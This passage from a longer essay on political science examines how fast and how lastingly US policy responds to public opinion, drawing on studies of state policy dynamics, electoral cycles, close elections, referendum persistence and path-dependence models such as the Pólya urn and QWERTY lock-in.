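The book's estimates also imply a much quicker response than the article's. Its main equation includes policy in each of the previous two years and gives every state an intercept of its own. The first-year effect is 0.08 for both kinds of policy. The two coefficients on past policy add up to 0.76 for economic issues and 0.65 for cultural ones, well below the article's 0.935, and the long-run multipliers are 0.31 and 0.24. Here are the response curves that follow from each set of coefficients (because of rounding, the economic one ends slightly above the book's own figure):

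| Years after a permanent shift | Article: social policy outside the South | Book: economic policy | Book: cultural policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| 50 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.23 |

The three columns are nearly the same at ten years but differ on what comes afterwards. In the book's figures, half of the response has arrived by the third or fourth year and little is left after the tenth, whereas in the article's figures half is still to come after the tenth.

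Leaving out the South doesn't reconcile them, since the book's coefficients for cultural policy outside the South imply a multiplier of only about 0.27. The state intercepts explain a little of the difference. Stephen Nickell showed in *Biases in Dynamic Models with Fixed Effects* (1981) that such intercepts lower estimated persistence, but only by about 0.02 with 84 years of data.

Noise in the policy score is a more interesting possible explanation. If a series has a true persistence of 0.935 and a third of its measured variation is noise, a regression on its last two values gives coefficients of about 0.43 and 0.32. The book's coefficients for economic policy are 0.42 and 0.34. This could be a coincidence, and Caughey and Warshaw state that their estimates account for measurement error. But a very persistent series measured with noise would look much like this one, so the faster curve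 doesn't rule out the slower one. The ten-year response, roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, seems the safest number to take from this work.

The book also compares each state's law with what most of its residents wanted on 72 policies, a check that doesn't depend on any of these coefficients. Policy matched majority opinion 40 percent of the time when an issue first arrived on the agenda, and an average of 70 percent of the time three decades later. Because this comparison measures congruence, the increase could reflect policy slowly responding to opinion or opinion moving towards the law. A bias towards the status quo would explain the low starting figure.

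### Why different regressions disagree

When the book compares states, a one-unit difference in opinion is associated with a difference of 0.52 in economic policy and 0.68 in cultural policy. These slopes are six to nine times the first-year effect of 0.08. Even perfect methods would disagree this much, because each measures the response at a different time after opinion changes.

Take a policy that follows the article's curve exactly, with nothing else affecting it. A researcher could find any of these slopes:

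| Comparison | Slope |
|---|---|
| Two states whose publics have always differed by one unit | 0.55 |
| One state with itself, 40 years before a one-unit shift and 40 years after | 0.37 |
| One state with itself, 70 years before the shift and 10 years after | 0.16 |
| One state's policy after a year, given where it stood before | 0.04 |

The cross-sectional comparison between states picks up everything that has accumulated over time. A fixed-effects model compares each state with its own average, which mixes recent responses with older ones in proportions that depend on when opinion moved. Only the model with lagged policy separates the size of the response from its speed, and it does so by assuming a shape for the response over time.

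Real data have problems that the example leaves out. A state's religious history may have shaped both its residents' views and its laws, which would inflate the cross-sectional slope. Fixed effects remove lasting traits like this one, but they also remove any real influence of opinion that appears only as a lasting difference between states. Liberal laws may also make people liberal. Adding lagged policy to the model helps somewhat, because opinion is then measured before the change in policy.

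*β* is the effect of opinion only if nothing else moves a state's opinion one year and its policy the next, after the model adjusts for the state's recent policies, its usual position and events that hit every state in the same year. This strong condition would fail if a party's leaders took up a new cause, persuaded their voters and then legislated, because *β* would then include the leaders' influence. Caughey and Warshaw acknowledge that they cannot rule out confounding.

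Almost tied elections for governor provide some evidence against the idea that being governed by one party changes what people want. Chance largely decided which party won these elections, so if the idea were right, opinion in states where a Republican barely won should have drifted away from opinion in states where a Democrat did. Two years later the difference was 0.02, with a range from −0.02 to 0.07. Voters' underlying preferences therefore don't seem to follow the party in power in the short run, though they still might over thirty years.

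### Do officials adapt, or do voters replace them?

Public opinion can change policy by changing which party governs or by changing what the party already in office does. To measure how much of the effect comes from changes in party control, Caughey and Warshaw add party control to the equation and check how far the coefficient on opinion falls. It falls by at most a quarter, so at least three quarters of the response happens without one party replacing the other.

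In his Niskanen Center interview, Warshaw gave a different figure for the share that comes through party control, about half. He also said that party control in the states is "almost uncorrelated with changes in public opinion" (the transcript has "option" for "opinion"), which is hard to reconcile with a share that large. The article's abstract describes the share as only a fraction. The published estimates are the better guide, although they are imprecise and depend on strong assumptions.

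Party control does affect policy. Caughey, in *Research*, summarises an earlier study with Warshaw and Yiqing Xu, which found that electing Democrats made state policy more liberal throughout 1936–2014 and that this effect roughly doubled in recent decades. But the public has little influence on policy through party control, because a shift in opinion barely changes which party wins. Instead, parties adjust their positions to follow opinion. For example, Cecil Andrus, a Democrat, won four elections for governor in conservative Idaho, and judging by his campaign donors, he was to the right of two Republican governors of liberal Rhode Island.

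Candidates have an electoral reason to follow public opinion. In elections to state lower houses between 1994 and 2018, Republicans did about six percentage points worse when either party's candidate was one standard deviation more conservative. Policy also followed opinion about as closely in years after an election as in other years, when the same officials were still in office.

Not everyone agrees that voters constrain state politicians in this way. Niskanen Center's *Can state politicians be held accountable to the public* presents Warshaw alongside Steven Rogers, whose book *Accountability in State Legislatures* argues that voters know too little about state politicians to hold them to account, partly because state news coverage has declined. Both could be partly right. Officials may fear a punishment that voters rarely inflict, and Caughey and Warshaw themselves find that voters turn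 against the governing party about equally whether it changed policy a lot or a little.

If officials can adapt without waiting for an election, something else must make policy slow. Caughey and Warshaw point to the number of people who can block a bill and to the scarcity of legislative time. In Wisconsin, support for expanding Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, rose from 69 percent of residents in 2010 to 82 percent in 2020. The legislature blocked the expansion throughout, although officials had ample information about what people wanted. A gerrymandered map protected the Republican majority even when Democrats won more votes.

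### What shorter studies can catch

Most research on opinion and policy covers a few years at most, so it could miss part of a policy response that may take decades.

Page and Shapiro, in the 1983 study described earlier, examined 357 cases in which American opinion had changed significantly, and tracked policy until a year after the later survey. Policy had moved in the same direction as opinion in 43 percent of cases, moved in the opposite direction in 22 percent, and not moved in 33 percent. The cases with no movement probably include both slow responses and absent ones, which can't be distinguished within a one-year window. On the article's curve, only 6.5 percent of the eventual effect occurs in the first year, although some of these opinion changes had been under way for longer than a year.

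In *Dynamic Representation* (1995), James Stimson, Michael MacKuen and Robert Erikson combined many survey questions into one measure of the national mood from the 1950s to the early 1990s, and found that federal policymaking followed it with a lag of about a year. The House of Representatives responded mainly by anticipating the next election, the Senate responded mainly through changes in membership, and the Supreme Court responded most weakly.

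Their result conflicts with the state studies less than it seems to. Stimson and his colleagues measured what officials did each year, such as how liberal their votes were. Caughey and Warshaw measured the laws in force, most of which earlier legislatures had passed. A legislature can turn sharply to the left in January and still have mostly conservative laws in December, so decisions can lag opinion by one year while laws lag it by ten.

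For *Affluence and Influence* (2012), Martin Gilens assembled national survey questions about proposed policy changes, including 1,779 from 1981 to 2002, and recorded whether the government adopted each change within four years of the survey. He found that adoption depended substantially on how many affluent people supported a proposal. When people on middle or low incomes disagreed with the affluent, their views made almost no difference.

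A proposal that became law in year six counts as a failure in these data. The Medicaid expansion shows how much that can matter. Congress passed it in 2010, and Caughey and Warshaw report majority support in every state, yet only twenty-six states had expanded Medicaid by the end of 2014. A four-year window would have recorded the other twenty-four states as failures, but twelve of them had adopted the expansion by the end of 2021, five because voters approved it by ballot initiative.

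The short window only partly undermines Gilens's conclusion. It lowers the measured influence of every group, so it can't by itself create a gap between rich and poor. It would exaggerate the gap if the rich get their way sooner than everyone else. That is possible, but his data don't show it. Pollsters also ask about changes that haven't happened yet, so popular proposals that governments adopted promptly tend to drop out of the surveys. His finding remains valid for influence over four years, which is 24 percent of the eventual effect on the article's curve and between 55 and 71 percent on the book's curves.

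### When governments respond within a year or two

Some responses are far quicker than any of these. The clearest cases come from sudden changes in who could vote, or whose votes counted.

American states gave women the vote at different times between 1869 and 1920. In *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History*, Grant Miller (2008) compared changes in spending and child deaths in states that had just extended the vote with changes in the other states. Within about a year of women gaining the vote, legislators' voting had shifted and local public health spending had risen by roughly 35 percent. Much of the money paid for door-to-door hygiene campaigns. Child mortality fell by 8 to 15 percent, and the fall was confined to infectious diseases that hygiene helps to prevent. A general improvement in living conditions should have reduced deaths from other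 causes too.

In *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health*, Thomas Fujiwara (2015) studied how electronic voting machines in effect extended the vote in Brazil. On paper ballots, voters had to write a candidate's name or number, and many people with little schooling left the ballot blank or filled it in wrongly. The machines guided voters through the steps and showed a photograph of the candidate. In 1998 only municipalities with more than 40,500 registered voters used them. Fujiwara compared municipalities just above and just below that threshold and found that the machines raised the share of valid votes by more than ten percentage points.

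The study compares health spending across states because state governments set the health budgets. States with many voters in large municipalities made most of the switch to voting machines in 1998, and the rest caught up in 2002, when the machines reached everyone. States where more poor people's votes counted moved money into health care within the same four-year term. Over eight years, the machines raised health spending by about a third. Less educated mothers had more prenatal visits and fewer underweight babies, while more educated mothers saw no such change.

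The responses that Miller and Fujiwara measured were so fast partly because they were changes in budgets, which governments set every year, whereas an index of 150 laws also reflects decisions made in earlier years. Bacteriology had also already shown the benefits of clean water and clean hands, so officials who wanted to please new voters only needed to pay for these measures.

Women's suffrage also gave officials an unusually clear political signal. They could doubt whether a shift of a few points in the polls was real or would last, but not that women had the vote and would keep it. The change was also far larger than an ordinary drift of opinion, since it nearly doubled the number of people entitled to vote.

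Extending the vote does not always have such visible results. The federal government dismantled the South's poll taxes and other barriers to voting in the 1960s, and MIT News reports that Caughey and Warshaw found it puzzling that responsiveness in the region did not change much. One possible explanation is that Caughey and Warshaw estimated how closely policy follows public opinion, while Miller and Fujiwara estimated one-time changes in policy. New voters can move policy to a new level once, as women did with health spending, without making it follow later changes in opinion any more closely.

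The measured lag also depends on the starting date. Legislatures took about a year to respond to American women once they could vote, but women had cared about their children's survival before then, and many had spent decades seeking the vote. The Seneca Falls convention demanded it in 1848, and the Nineteenth Amendment secured it nationally in 1920.

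## Does influence depend on when the next election is?

People who already have the vote also have to wait, because they can change their minds on any day but can replace their officials only at an election. Under four-year terms, a voter who changes her mind the week after an election waits almost four years to act on it, while one who changes her mind the week before waits a few days. If voters change their minds at an even rate through the term, the average wait is two years. The rate probably isn't quite even, because campaigns persuade people shortly before they vote, which shortens the average wait, and new governments can disappoint people in their first months, which lengthens it.

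Some legislatures stagger their elections. American senators serve six years, and a third of the seats come up for election every two years. On average, the first third of senators therefore face the voters one year after a lasting shift in opinion, the next third after three years, and the last third after five.

### How the calendar distorts a measurement

Suppose a country votes every four years and policy changes only at elections, when it moves all the way to what people want. Two years after people's preferences shift permanently by one unit, policy has moved by one unit if an election has been held since the shift, and by zero if not. The two cases are equally likely, so a researcher who averages over many shifts gets a response of 0.5, although no single shift produced that response.

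Officials can also respond before they face a vote, and may do so more as it gets closer. Suppose that they close 2 percent of the gap between policy and public preferences in the first year of a term, 4 percent in the second, 8 percent in the third and 16 percent in the fourth, which ends with the election. The response to a permanent one-unit shift then depends on when in the term it began:

| Shift at the start of | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
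|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| Year 2 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Year 3 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Year 4 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |

The starting date matters a lot at first, but not after four years, because by then every shift has been through one year of each kind. A researcher with data only from election years would see 16 percent of the gap close in a year and, assuming that rate continued, would predict a response of 0.50 after four years. A researcher with data only from the first year of each term would predict 0.08. The average rate over the cycle, 7.5 percent a year, gives the correct four-year response but doesn't show that the first-year response varies eightfold with the starting date.

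In the notation used earlier, *K*(*t*, *s*) depends on where *s* falls in the term as well as on the gap between *t* and *s*. This dependence is easier to handle than lock-in because the electoral cycle repeats. Researchers can estimate a separate curve for each year of the term, or measure only over whole terms. Otherwise, some measurement windows may contain an election and others may not. Gilens's four-year window always includes an American presidential election, whereas the single year that Page and Shapiro allowed after their later survey may include no federal election.

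### Do officials respond more as an election approaches?

The US Senate seems well suited to testing this, because on any bill some senators are months from an election and others are more than four years from one. Researchers can therefore compare how the two groups vote on the same bill. Elling (1982) and Thomas (1985), in *Election proximity, reelection intent, and senatorial roll-call voting*, discussed whether senators move closer to their constituents late in the term, with those more liberal than their states moving right and those more conservative moving left. But as Huber and Gordon (2004) note in *Accountability and Coercion*, neither study measured what constituents wanted. Without that measure, a senator who moves towards the centre may be moving towards her state's views or away from them.

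Gerald Wright and Michael Berkman argued in 1986 that senators moderate before elections. In *Do U.S. Senators Moderate Strategically?* (Bernstein, Wright and Berkman 1988), Robert Bernstein blamed this conclusion on flawed methods. Wright and Berkman replied that most researchers agreed on the general direction senators moved, and that the dispute was over concepts and interpretation.

Presidents' budgets allow a more direct comparison, because pollsters repeatedly ask the public about spending on the same programmes. *The Conditional Nature of Presidential Responsiveness to Public Opinion* (Canes-Wrone and Shotts, 2004) compared these answers with what presidents proposed to spend. Presidents seeking re-election followed opinion more closely when the election was near. According to Newswise's *Presidential responsiveness in election year politics*, presidents whose approval ratings were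 well above or below average were the most likely to take unpopular positions. This may be because a single decision is less likely to determine whether they are re-elected. These findings concern proposals, which Congress can reject.

The most detailed estimates are for trial judges in Pennsylvania, who serve ten-year terms and then face a retention election, in which voters decide only whether to keep them. Judges in the same district can face election in different years, which helped Huber and Gordon separate the effect of an approaching election from general changes in sentencing. They studied 22,095 sentences for aggravated assault, rape and robbery in the 1990s, adjusting for the sentencing guidelines and details of the defendant and the case. Just before an election, judges gave sentences 2.9 to 4.3 months longer than just after one, when the median sentence was about a year. The lowest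 estimate comes from comparing each judge's sentences with the same judge's sentences at other times. Across all these cases, electoral pressure added an estimated 1,818 to 2,705 years of prison.

The judges don't seem to have been moving towards what voters wanted as elections approached. The increase was largest in the most liberal districts, and in moderate and conservative ones Huber and Gordon couldn't distinguish it from zero. They think this is because voters hear almost nothing about sentencing until someone publicises a case in which a judge seems to have been too lenient. A judge near an election therefore has a reason to be harsh even where voters who followed the trials would prefer leniency. Huber and Gordon cite an experiment in which almost everyone who read a newspaper account of a sentence wanted a harsher one, while far fewer of those who read a fuller account of the court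 proceedings thought the sentence too lenient.

Bouton, Conconi and colleagues (2019) found a similar pattern in Senate votes on gun control, the environment and reproductive rights, issues that only minorities of voters care about intensely. Senators tended to follow their own preferences early in the term and to move towards these minorities as re-election approached. Democrats, for example, became more favourable to gun owners. If most people in a state want gun control but only its opponents choose a senator based on that issue, an approaching election reduces the majority's influence.

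The public's influence has grown before an election only if officials respond more strongly to a given difference in what people want. A change in officials' behaviour alone doesn't show this.

### Evidence against a cycle

Even the sentencing cycle doesn't appear in every state. Dippel and Poyker (2019), in *How Common are Electoral Cycles in Criminal Sentencing?*, collected more than three million sentencing decisions from ten states and ran the same analysis on the violent crimes in each. They confirmed the cycle in the three states where earlier researchers had found one, with sentences increasing by 4.3 months in Washington, 3.0 in North Carolina and 15.2 in Pennsylvania, though the statistical significance of the Washington and Pennsylvania results depends on how the margin of error is calculated. They found no statistically significant cycle in the six other states with elected judges.

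That doesn't prove that judges in those six states ignore elections. Alabama's estimate, 4.4 months, is about as large as Washington's but much noisier. Still, Dippel and Poyker found stronger cycles where judges more often faced challengers and where their campaigns attracted more donors, so judges may feel little pressure from an uncontested election. They also suspect that the states in earlier studies were unusual. Public concern about electoral sentencing may have led those states to digitise their records first, which made them the easiest to study.

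Lotteries provide cleaner evidence about legislators. After redrawing district boundaries, some states use a lottery to decide which state senators get two-year terms and which get four-year terms. Titiunik (2016), in *Drawing Your Senator from a Jar*, compared the two groups in Arkansas, Illinois and Texas, and found that senators with the shorter terms didn't seem more responsive to their constituents. Pomirchy (2023), in *Electoral Proximity and Issue-Specific Responsiveness*, added Florida and matched more than 2,000 roll-call votes with surveys of what constituents wanted on each issue. He too found no statistically significant difference in responsiveness.

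Part of the disagreement probably comes from the kind of decision being studied. A budget proposal or a court sentence is one person's decision, and that person can change it at short notice and gets the blame if it's unpopular. A state senator, by contrast, casts many votes that few constituents hear about. Caughey and Warshaw's results suggest that election timing matters little for state policy as a whole.

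### Changes that last only until the vote

A government may also behave differently before an election without responding to any change in what people want. William Nordhaus set out a theory of this in *The Political Business Cycle* (1975), in which voters judge a government by recent economic conditions and largely forget earlier ones. A government can therefore stimulate the economy before an election, when voters will enjoy the extra jobs, and fight the resulting inflation afterwards.

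Suppose a government raises benefits by 3 percent in every election year and cuts them by the same amount the year after. If opinion happens to shift towards higher benefits just before an election, a researcher with a one-year window will record a strong response that disappears a year later. To distinguish this from influence, the researcher can check whether benefits also rise before elections when people don't want them to, and whether the rise lasts through the following year. The sentencing cycle follows the same pattern. Huber and Gordon estimate that judges become less severe again at the start of a new term, although the people they have already sentenced still serve the extra months.

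### One close election can matter for decades

An election can also prolong the effects of a brief shift in opinion. *Long-Term Consequences of Election Results* (Fowler and Hall, 2015) compared districts where a Republican barely won with districts where a Republican barely lost. Chance largely decides such close contests, so the result should account for later differences between the districts. Republicans who barely won a seat in the House of Representatives were 39.1 percentage points more likely to vote conservatively than Democrats who barely won one. The gap was 42.6 points in the Senate and about 40 in state legislatures.

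The winner's party was also more likely to win the seat again. The figures for the House, in percentage points, are:

| Elections after the close one | Party's advantage in winning the seat | Gap in conservative voting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 39.1 |
| 1 | 49 | 16.7 |
| 2 | 34 | 11.1 |
| 3 | 24 | 8.2 |
| 5 | 9 | 2.8 |

An advantage of 9 points ten years later means that, in an otherwise even district, the party wins about 54 or 55 percent of the time. That isn't a firm hold on the seat, but it's remarkable that any advantage remains from an election that was practically a coin toss. If each result affected only the next one, the advantage at the second election would be 0.49 × 0.49, or 24 points, but Fowler and Hall found 34. Incumbents seem to become harder to beat the longer they serve.

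This persistence seems to come from individual politicians rather than their parties. It is much shorter in states with term limits and longer when the close contest was for an open seat, where the candidates tend to be younger. In the Senate, a narrow win still affected how a state's senators voted more than thirty years later. Even in districts that lean strongly towards one party, a narrow win by the other makes the winning party more likely to hold the seat for three or four elections.

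More than half of the total voting gap in the House over eight terms comes after the term that the voters were filling. In a tied district, a temporary shift of a fraction of a percentage point can therefore have effects for twelve years if it coincides with election day, but may have none if it comes a month later. Across a whole legislature, many of these accidents cancel out because each party wins about half of the tied districts, unless something moves every district in the same direction, such as a scandal in the last week of a national campaign.

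### Choosing between candidates or changing them

In principle, voters could bring such a legislator round without replacing her. Fowler and Hall found little sign of this. The gap in voting shrinks almost in step with the party's advantage in winning the seat, as it would if incumbents kept voting the way they did when they arrived. (It shrinks slightly faster, to 43 percent of its original size after one election while the party's advantage falls to 49 percent, so there is room for a little moderation.)

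In *Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?*, Lee, Moretti and Butler (2004) had tested the same idea differently. They used 915 close House contests between 1946 and 1995 and measured representatives' voting records with scores from 0 to 100 by Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal group. After the next election, representatives from districts that a Democrat had barely won the first time scored 21.2 points more liberal than those from districts that a Democrat had barely lost.

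Some of that gap must come from the winning party's better chance of winning again. A narrow win raised the party's chance of holding the seat at the next election by 0.48, and Democrats and Republicans in these districts differed by 47.6 points. Multiplying the two gives 22.8 points, which accounts for the whole gap. If politicians also moderated when they were vulnerable, the gap would have been larger than 22.8, because incumbents could risk being more partisan than challengers. Lee and colleagues concluded that voters at general elections choose between the policies on offer but do little to change them. They noted that primaries might still pull candidates towards voters.

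This seems to contradict Caughey and Warshaw, who attribute most of the response in the states to parties adapting rather than replacing each other, but both could be right. Lee and colleagues varied how safe a seat was, but not what its voters wanted. If a district became more liberal and both parties then nominated slightly more liberal candidates, the difference between the candidates could stay the same while policy followed opinion. Caughey and Warshaw's calculation also counts a party as adapting when it replaces a retiring legislator with a more liberal one, even though neither politician changed position.

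Matsusaka's comparison of legislators' votes with referendum results also favours selection. He found little support for theories that rely on legislators' fear of losing office, and more for those in which voters pick legislators who already think as they do. If selection is the main route, voters' influence may take much longer to show than the average two-year wait for an election, because voters who have changed their minds may have to wait for the incumbent to retire.

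### Would more frequent votes help?

Replacing four-year terms with two-year terms would cut the average wait for an election from two years to one. That saves little time if half of the eventual response takes ten years to appear, as in Caughey and Warshaw's 2018 article. Shorter terms may also have drawbacks. In the lotteries Titiunik studied, senators who drew two-year terms abstained more often, introduced fewer bills, and raised and spent significantly more money.

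Shorter terms have a less obvious effect on steadiness. With four-year terms, a public mood that lasts one year has a one in four chance of coinciding with an election, and if it does, it shapes policy for four years. With two-year terms, the chance is one in two and the effect lasts two years. The expected effect is one year of changed policy in both cases, so shorter terms would make these chance policy changes more common but briefer.

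That calculation ignores the advantages of incumbency, and the evidence on how they vary with term length is mixed. Fowler and Hall found that in Congress, a close election's effect on party control of the seat remained detectable for twelve years in the House and thirty-six in the Senate, which is six terms in each. In state legislatures, it remained detectable for twenty-six years in lower chambers, where terms are typically two years, but only twenty in upper chambers, where they are typically four.

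Term limits do more to shorten the effects of a single election result, but they weaken legislators' incentive to work. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research brief *State elections policy choices and accountability* reports that legislators who can't run again sponsor fewer bills, serve on fewer committees and miss more votes, though how they vote doesn't noticeably change.

Recall votes let citizens remove an official mid-term, so the wait to remove one could fall to the months it takes to organise a vote. But recall could also make officials always act as if an election were near. If it had that effect on Pennsylvania's judges, Huber and Gordon's estimates imply that the average sentence would be about 1.5 to 2 months longer. Where voters hear about only one kind of mistake, the shorter wait would not be worth that effect.

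Referendums avoid some of these problems, because people vote on the law itself and don't have to accept a candidate's other positions. They can also be quick, as the repeals of state laws described earlier were, but that speed can turn a passing mood into law. One safeguard would be to require a second vote two years later before the law takes effect, so that a lasting majority would still get its law but a mood that lasts one year couldn't win both votes.

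## How long do past choices last, and can later majorities undo them?

A narrow vote on a law could matter for much longer than a narrow vote on a candidate, because a law stays in force until someone repeals it, while a politician has to win again within a few years. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff measured how much longer by tracing what happened to more than 800 state policies that Americans had voted on in close referendums since 1900. The abstract of his paper appears in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023).

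### Narrow wins and narrow losses

Suppose someone counted how many of the laws that voters approved in 1920 are still in force. The number might be high because the 1920 votes had lasting effects, or because people went on wanting the same things and would have passed the laws later anyway.

To separate these possibilities, Freitas-Groff applied to laws the method Fowler and Hall had used for candidates. He compared measures that barely passed with measures that barely failed, all within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold (usually 50 percent). If the vote made no lasting difference, the measures that failed would eventually be in force about as often as those that passed. Statisticians call this method regression discontinuity because the researcher looks for a jump in later outcomes at the threshold.

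Freitas-Groff found that passing a measure raised the chance that the policy was in force 20, 40 and even 100 years later by over 40 percentage points. After a century, just under 80 percent of the measures that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40 percent of those that narrowly failed, which had become law at some later attempt. So if passing a policy never makes it less likely to exist later, about four in every ten of these policies would have been in force after a century however the vote had gone, two would have been absent either way, and the other four depended on the result of a vote that was practically a coin toss.

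This is far more persistence than the state opinion data imply. At Caughey and Warshaw's yearly persistence of 0.935, a one-off push would retain 26 percent of its effect after 20 years, 7 percent after 40 and 0.1 percent after 100. Their index probably changes mainly because of issues legislators are working on, whereas many of the laws in Freitas-Groff's sample may have gone decades without anyone in office thinking about them.

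The gap between winners and losers narrowed mainly in the first few decades, when most of the losers that eventually passed did so, and hardly narrowed after that. This could be because laws become harder to change as they age, or because some results were easier to reverse than others from the start. Suppose that 40 percent of results never reverse, and that each year 3 percent of the others that have not yet reversed do so. The gap would fall from 100 points to 73 after 20 years, 58 after 40 and 43 after 100. Reversals would become rarer over time even though no individual law had become harder to change.

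Freitas-Groff found similar persistence in congressional legislation, in state legislation and in referendums outside the United States. Some of these samples are much smaller, so their long-run figures are less certain.

### Why doesn't anyone undo them?

Policies might last because voters come to like whatever they have, or because a policy creates a group that defends it, as a farm subsidy creates farmers who depend on it. Freitas-Groff looked for both effects and found no evidence of either. He also found little sign that persistence varies with how hard it is to get a measure on the ballot, as it would if procedure were the main obstacle to change. Persistence wasn't limited to trivial laws. Neither a policy's importance, which he scored on a five-point scale, nor official forecasts of its effect on the state budget predicted how long the result would last.

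He thinks a loss of attention best fits the evidence. An issue usually reaches the ballot when interest in it is unusually high. Interest then falls back to its normal level, which for most issues is close to none, and the result stays in place by default. If the chance that anyone takes an issue up again is 1 percent each year, half of all such issues will go untouched for 69 years, even if every attempt at change would succeed.

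If this explanation is right, policies that interest more people should persist less, and they do, though the difference is modest. Freitas-Groff found smaller effects for measures that directly affected more people and for those whose subject had received more news coverage before the election. In his simulations, passing a policy with more than 55 percent support also had about a quarter less effect after a century, because a policy that popular has a good chance of passing later if it fails. Proposals that allow for compromise, such as taxes, also seem less persistent, since a weaker version often passes after the original fails.

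The attention explanation also implies that most old laws are not locked in. A majority that noticed an unpopular law could repeal it, as voters often did in the referendums that Matsusaka studied. A shift in opinion alone might therefore have no effect on an old law for fifty years, but with a campaign it might change the law in two years. To tell a neglected law from a locked-in one, a researcher has to find out whether anyone has seriously tried to repeal it.

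### Defeats that don't last

Advocates who lose narrowly often try again. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, studied 1,640 referendums on preserving open land that 1,031 American municipalities held between 1988 and 2012. In the five years after a vote, towns that had narrowly rejected a measure held on average 0.47 more land referendums than towns that had narrowly approved one, and passed 0.28 more. The researchers conclude that voters often reverse an initial defeat.

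This is compatible with Freitas-Groff's results. At the first vote, the winning town moves one measure ahead of the losing town. If the losing town passes 0.28 more measures over the next five years, the winning town is still 0.72 ahead. For a campaigner deciding whether to try again, reversing roughly a quarter of narrow defeats within five years counts as "often", but most defeats still stand. Even after a century, fewer than four in ten narrowly defeated measures in Freitas-Groff's data were in force.

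Land preservation is also unusually easy to put to voters again. If they refuse to buy one farm, the town can propose another the next year. The 0.28 is not strictly a count of reversed defeats, because Gill and colleagues could not tell whether a later measure concerned the same land. Some of the difference may also come from the winning towns, which have just bought land and may not want more for a while. On average, the losing towns' funding for land conservation never reaches that of the towns that won at first.

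Repeated attempts seem to help. When towns that had rejected a proposal by less than ten points voted on it again within five years, its margin improved by 10.7 points on average. That may be because voters warm to a familiar proposal, or because an unusually bad result tends to be followed by a more typical one. Either way, the long-run effect of a defeat depends partly on whether the proposal's supporters stay organised. Freitas-Groff estimates that if nobody would otherwise have tried again, a successful campaign raises the chance that the policy exists later by about 60 percentage points, rather than about 40.

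In his data, later publics reversed narrow defeats more often than narrow victories. After a century, almost 40 percent of the policies that had narrowly lost were in force, while just over 20 percent of those that had narrowly won no longer were.

### An urn in which early draws count most

Path dependence means that later outcomes depend on the order or content of earlier events, even after the causes of those events are gone. Puffert's *Path Dependence* describes how choices made under temporary conditions can persist long after those conditions change. The simplest model is the Pólya urn.

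An urn starts with one red and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats. After *k* draws the urn holds *k* + 2 balls. If draw *k* had been red instead of black, the urn would hold one more red ball and one fewer black, so the red share would be 1/(*k* + 2) higher.

On average, this difference stays the same forever. If the urn is 60 percent red, there is a 60 percent chance that the next ball added is red, so the expected share remains 60 percent. Changing draw *k* therefore moves the expected final share of red by exactly 1/(*k* + 2):

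| Draw | Effect on the expected final share | Variance of the final share settled so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1/3 (33 points) | 33% |
| 2nd | 1/4 (25 points) | 50% |
| 10th | 1/12 (8 points) | 83% |
| 30th | 1/32 (3 points) | 94% |
| 100th | 1/102 (1 point) | 98% |

The last column shows the fraction of the uncertainty about the final share, measured as variance, that the draws so far have removed. The first two draws remove half of it, and only 2 percent remains after the hundredth.

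The first draw matters so much because it changes the odds of every later one, whereas the hundredth has so far added only its own ball. After a hundred draws, the urn holds 102 balls. Drawing red rather than black first adds one red ball directly. It also raises the chance of red in each of the next 99 draws from one third to two thirds, which adds 33 more red balls on average. The total is 34 of the 102 balls, or one third.

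In the earlier notation, *K*(*t*, *s*), the effect at date *t* of a change at date *s*, is 1/(*s* + 2) for every later *t*. It depends only on when the change came, not on how much time has passed since. A researcher who measured the effect of the first few draws and applied that estimate to the hundredth would overestimate the hundredth draw's influence about thirtyfold.

The early draws have a large effect because the urn is almost empty. If it started with fifty balls of each colour, the first draw would move the final share by only 1/101. So a vote on how to regulate a new industry may shape more of what follows than an equally close vote on an industry that already has a century of rules.

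### When one option takes everything

The urn usually ends up with a mixture of colours, and every final share between 0 and 1 is equally likely. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (W. Brian Arthur, 1989) describes a process that ends with a single winner.

In his model, people arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between technologies A and B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Both technologies have increasing returns: each becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Once one is far enough ahead, even people who naturally prefer the other choose the leader, so its lead can only grow.

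Suppose this happens when the lead reaches ten users. Until then, each new user moves A's lead up or down by one with equal probability. If A is *d* users ahead, its chance of winning is (10 + *d*)/20. Changing one user's taste from B to A moves the lead by two, so it raises A's chance of winning by 10 percentage points. On average, a hundred users choose before the lock, and each has this much influence. Users who arrive later have none. In the urn, by contrast, influence shrinks steadily but never reaches zero.

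The winner can also be the worse technology. In one of Arthur's examples, A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 1 for every ten people who adopt it, while B starts at 4 and gains 3 for the same number. Everyone chooses A because it is always worth more than B would be to its first user. But after a hundred adoptions, A is worth 20, while B would have been worth 34 if people had adopted it instead.

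### Has an inferior standard ever won?

The most famous alleged case is the typewriter keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), Paul David argued that typists learned the QWERTY layout because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. A rival layout by August Dvorak was supposedly much faster. David cited US Navy experiments in which the extra speed repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days of full-time work, yet hardly anyone switched.

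In *The Fable of the Keys*, Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis (1990) argued that the Navy tests were badly designed and that Dvorak himself may have been involved in them. They also cited a 1956 government study that found retraining typists on Dvorak's layout had no advantage over giving them more practice on QWERTY. They argued more broadly that a much better standard creates an opportunity for profit, because its owner can lend machines, pay for training or sell equipment that works with both standards. A bad standard should therefore survive only if replacing it would cost more than the change is worth.

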